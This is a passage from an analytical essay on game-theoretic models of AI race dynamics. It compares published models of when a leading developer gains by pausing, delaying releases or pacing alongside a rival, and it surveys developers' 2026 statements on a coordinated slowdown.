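Suppose such a pause removed C's own accident risk entirely. If accidents are shared and the risks over ten generations are those from the previous section (34% for C, 40% for R), C wins 40% of races when it stays in front without pausing. After a pause, it would win 60% if it were still ahead and none if it weren't, so pausing improves its chance of winning only if it is at least two-thirds likely to keep its lead. If accidents are private, a 44% chance of keeping the lead is enough, because C can still win from behind when R has an accident. If C cares only about avoiding a shared disaster, it should pause however likely it is to lose its lead.

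### Learning before deploying

A pause is worthwhile for C only if C learns something from it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, models this kind of learning. Each player's knowledge of a technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of rising by one level. A player can wait, or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. Deploying at the limit of its knowledge is dangerous, but deploying one level below is much safer. A player at level 3 can't cause a disaster.

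Suppose C is at level 2 and R is at level 1. In one of the draft's examples, each player has a 25% chance of moving up per period, a version one level below the limit carries a 5% risk of disaster, and losing the race is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If a version at the limit carries a 25% risk, the safest stable outcome is that both players wait. C then reaches level 3 before R reaches level 2 in 57% of races, and wins safely. In the other 43%, R catches up and both deploy the less capable version. The chance of a disaster over the whole race is about 4%.

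If a version at the limit carries a risk of only 15%, both players deploy immediately, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 16%. Making the technology somewhat safer makes the race more dangerous because it removes the reason to wait.

Even in the favorable case, waiting is only slightly better for C than deploying. With a disaster counted as a loss of 1, C's expected loss is 0.096 if it waits and 0.098 if it deploys the safer version immediately. Waiting gives C time to master the technology but also gives R time to catch up. C accepts this because it expects R to be careful once R has caught up. If C expected R to deploy at the limit of its knowledge instead, C would do better to deploy first.

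The most dangerous rival in this model is one that is behind, badly wants to avoid losing, and already has technology that works fairly well. It deploys at the limit of its knowledge because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls. C could therefore make the race safer by letting such a rival catch up, but C would give up the lead it hoped to keep.

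Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge arrives at the same rate for both players, whether or not they have deployed anything. They also assume that nothing compounds and that C has no speed penalty. Real developers often have to build a system before they can learn how it fails, so they may learn less during a complete stop than the model suggests.

### Holding back what a rival would copy

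C can also keep working and delay only the release. Blanken and Lepore (2011), in *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, modeled states that can introduce new weapons, copy a rival's, or withdraw from the contest. They found that a state with a large technological lead should sometimes hold back weapons it could build and introduce them only to outdo a rival's efforts.

They developed this from an idea that Admiral Jackie Fisher called "plunging". Fisher led the Royal Navy when it launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a battleship that made every older one obsolete. Most of the older ones were British or belonged to navies that Britain already outnumbered, so a leader that makes existing weapons obsolete also destroys its own earlier advantage. Blanken (2017) applied the argument to the United States in *America Needs a New ‘Dreadnought Strategy’*. He thought the country could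 help prevent dangerous rivals from rising by developing military technology more slowly.

Withholding its advances benefits C by reducing diffusion. With exponential growth and a diffusion rate of 0.6 a year, this could keep C in front for up to a year longer.

The comparison with battleships is imperfect. AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas navies keep their ships for decades, so a sudden release by C would make little of R's work obsolete. C would also give up income from its best products while it waited. And the finding applies to states with significant leads, whereas C is only slightly ahead.

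### Waiting for a rival that will not wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the clearest account of how waiting can fail. Because the shared loss cancels out, as the previous section explained, going first in a winner-take-all race is better than going second when

value of the technology > cost / chance of safety

But going first is profitable in itself only when

value > (cost + chance of disaster × loss) / chance of safety

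Suppose the technology costs 6 to deploy, has a 60% chance of being safe, and would cause each player a loss of 100 if it failed. Deploying first is better than letting a rival do so when the technology's value is above 10, but it is profitable only when the value is above about 77. The paper calls the range in between, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". At a value of 50, for example, a player expects to lose 16 by deploying and 40 by letting its rival deploy. A worse disaster widens the region. If the loss were 1,000, it would stretch from 10 to about 677.

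In the AI race, as the paper describes it, a player that holds back is still exposed to its rival's mistake. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

But the example also allows for neither player deploying, in which case neither loses anything, and 0 is better than −16. C should therefore wait if it expects R to wait, and deploy only if it expects R to deploy. The paper reaches its bleak result by assuming that each player expects the other to accelerate, on the grounds that the race is already under way. That may be accurate, but the size of the disaster does matter to players who might still agree to stop.

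Waiting is even harder if C believes it is safer than R. Suppose C thinks its own system has a 66% chance of being safe and R's only 60%. By going first, C lowers the expected loss from a disaster by 6, which is exactly what it gives up by deploying. C would then deploy at any positive value. The paper calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium".

C could wait if coming second brought a large enough reward. In this example, each player would have to guarantee the other about 47% of the prize to keep both from deploying earlier than is best for them jointly. A regulator could also require a large deposit from anyone who deploys, and keep it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster, and nobody could post that much if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still narrow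 the suicide region.

### Racing, pacing and a moving safety threshold

In that comparison, the danger is the same whoever moves first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how fast the two firms go. The model tracks each firm's capability and a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that people currently know how to handle safely.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold rises at a constant speed v, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm that races therefore pulls away from safety, and a firm that pauses lets safety catch up. The hazard rate depends on whichever firm is more advanced:

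hazard = 0, if its capability is at or below the safety threshold

hazard = λ₀ + φ(distance above the threshold), if it is higher

The function φ never falls as the distance grows, and its slope never increases. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Stopping doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems that are already too advanced remain dangerous until safety catches up with them.

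Until a disaster happens, each firm earns

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β, so progress by both firms together makes both richer. These letters are unrelated to the α and β in earlier models.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, while the leader chooses the best moment to pause and let it catch up. Once level, both firms race if they are below the safety threshold and move at speed v if they are on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety would take too long.

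Which strategy can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the true hazard, which may rise. The middle column uses α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − v) × (α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
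| Above (1 − v) × α | Above 1 | Pacing |

When two level firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − v) × (α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, the extra growth is worth the risk to both. The upper limit is (1 − v) × α, the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of safety when its rival always races. If the hazard is higher than that, a short slowdown is worthwhile for the firm even though its rival doesn't slow down.

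C's problem is hardest in the middle range, because the value of waiting depends on what R does after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and C is exactly on the safety threshold, with a small lead of 0.1. If one unit of time is a year, racing is worth 0.345 times C's current annual profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 times that profit if R keeps racing after catching up, and 0.370 times if R also slows down.

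Even in the good outcome, C gives up its lead for safety, and the two firms then advance side by side. The bigger its lead, the less willing C is to give it up. If the hazard in this example is constant, C waits only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29, or three and a half months of work at full speed. With a longer lead, C does better to race forever. R's 10% speed advantage would matter less once both firms were pacing, since neither would be going as fast as it could.

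More danger makes restraint easier in this model, the opposite of the result in the suicide region, because here slowing down reduces the danger itself and the rival can respond by slowing down too. Faster safety research also helps. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing can last at much lower levels of hazard. Pacing is also easier to sustain when developers are patient, because the worst hazards of a race come late.

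The firms can sustain pacing, where each advances only as fast as safety does, by threatening to race forever if the other ever departs from that pace. If the hazard is low and the firms are impatient enough, no threat works, and two firms that start level on the safety threshold always race.

Several of the assumptions favor waiting. Safety advances at the same rate even if nobody funds it, and capability doesn't speed up its own growth, so a rival doesn't accelerate while the leader pauses. The firms also have to discount the future faster than joint racing raises their profits. In the numerical example, a dollar a year from now is worth 5 cents today. The assumption that firms care only about their own profits works against waiting, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

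### Capabilities a rival cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know that a company has stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. In this version of their model, only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger or become visible to the other firm.

A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of (1 − v) × delay before its rival can react, so a longer delay gives it a larger lead. If the rival then races too, it can't close the gap, because both firms are now at full speed.

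The next table works this out for the same example, with a constant hazard and one unit of time again equal to a year.

| Hazard rate per year | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 5 weeks |
| 0.7 | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any |

The weeks and months come from illustrative numbers, but the pattern is informative. A few weeks of secrecy can end pacing when the danger is barely high enough to make it worthwhile. With any delay, racing also remains a possible outcome at every level of danger.

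Secrecy protects C's lead from diffusion, but it also makes it harder for C to persuade R to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to show their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. A rival would then notice a sprint sooner.

Openness can increase the risk of catastrophe near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* agrees that reliable monitoring helps at first, because a leader that can see its rival is far from deployment knows it has time for safety work. But a follower that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. The paper recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize, so that a follower loses less if the leader finishes first.

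### How large a lead survives a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks whether two states would impose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no chance of causing one. A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to developing as carefully as possible than to stopping.

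If the frontrunner pauses and its rival races, the formulas in the paper's appendix reduce to

frontrunner's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−(lead − 0.15) / uncertainty))

The rival gains 0.15 in speed by accepting the 15% risk. A frontrunner that pauses remains the favorite only if its lead is larger than this gain. The uncertainty, which the table sets at 0.1, reflects how little anyone knows about whether and how superintelligence can be built.

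| Frontrunner's lead | Wins if both pause | Wins if only it pauses | Chance of catastrophe if only it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 73% | 38% | 9% |
| 0.15 | 82% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 0.30 | 95% | 82% | 3% |

In this model, if both developers race, the chance of catastrophe is 15% regardless of the frontrunner's lead. A frontrunner that pauses alone therefore always makes the world safer, but if its lead is small, it will probably lose the race.

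Whether each state wants to pause depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Suppose the winner takes everything and the lead is 0.10. If a catastrophe is less than 2.8 times as bad as a win is good, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between 2.8 and 4.3 times, there are two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where both pause, so the result depends on trust. Above 4.3 times, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival pauses too, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

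With a lead of 0.30, the frontrunner always prefers to pause, but its rival keeps racing unless a catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as a win is good. In this fourth case, which the paper calls Subversion, the rival tries to exploit the frontrunner's restraint. A longer lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the rival less willing to join it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI has been rising among experts, the public and governments, and that a moratorium may be closer to states' interests than critics assume. The evidence for rising concern is stronger than the evidence that leaders already think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. The 15% figure is based on surveys of researchers, whose results vary widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which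 campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the paper's model, states choose only once, so a frontrunner can't pause for a few months, see what its rival does and start again.

### What developers have said and done

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 tied pausing to having a significant lead over competitors. This fits the moratorium model and the calculation of C's allowance, in which C can pause only if its lead is long enough. Under such a policy, a company in a close race would not pause, although the pressure to cut corners is greatest there.

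Fudenberg and Koh's model implies the opposite, because a leader with a small lead has less to lose by letting its rival catch up. Which conclusion holds depends on what R would do after catching up. If R would slow down, C should pause while its lead is small. If R would keep racing, C needs a lead long enough to finish its safety work and still be ahead.

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were asking for a collective slowdown. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei and several other founders signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)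 quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. The labs are in that position only if they think the danger is fairly low. When the perceived danger is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm would rather pace itself if it could count on the other to do the same, so the labs need to convince each other that they will. The money at stake also stands in the way. Axios calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

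In September, Amodei published an essay asking for coordinated pacing to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

The running example shows why a follower might share that suspicion. If C and R both stop for two months, C is still three months ahead when they start again. If both then move at the same agreed speed, C's care no longer puts it at a disadvantage, and R can never overtake it. C would get both safety and its lead, so its proposal also serves its own interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms reach a stable arrangement after the follower races until the two are level, which would be less favorable to C. An agreement that kept C ahead would have to offer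 R something else, such as a share of the prize.

Developers would also need to agree on when to stop. An earlier proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, made tests for dangerous capabilities the trigger. If a failed test stopped everyone, a company would not fall behind by testing its own models strictly. Without such a rule, the company that tests most carefully finds the most reasons to stop, and it falls behind its rivals when it stops alone.

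Anthropic delayed pretraining for at least six weeks from November without waiting for an agreement. If C stopped all its work for that long while R continued, it would use up most of its seven-week allowance at b = 0.39. At b = 0.25, the pause would be nearly twice as long as C's allowance.
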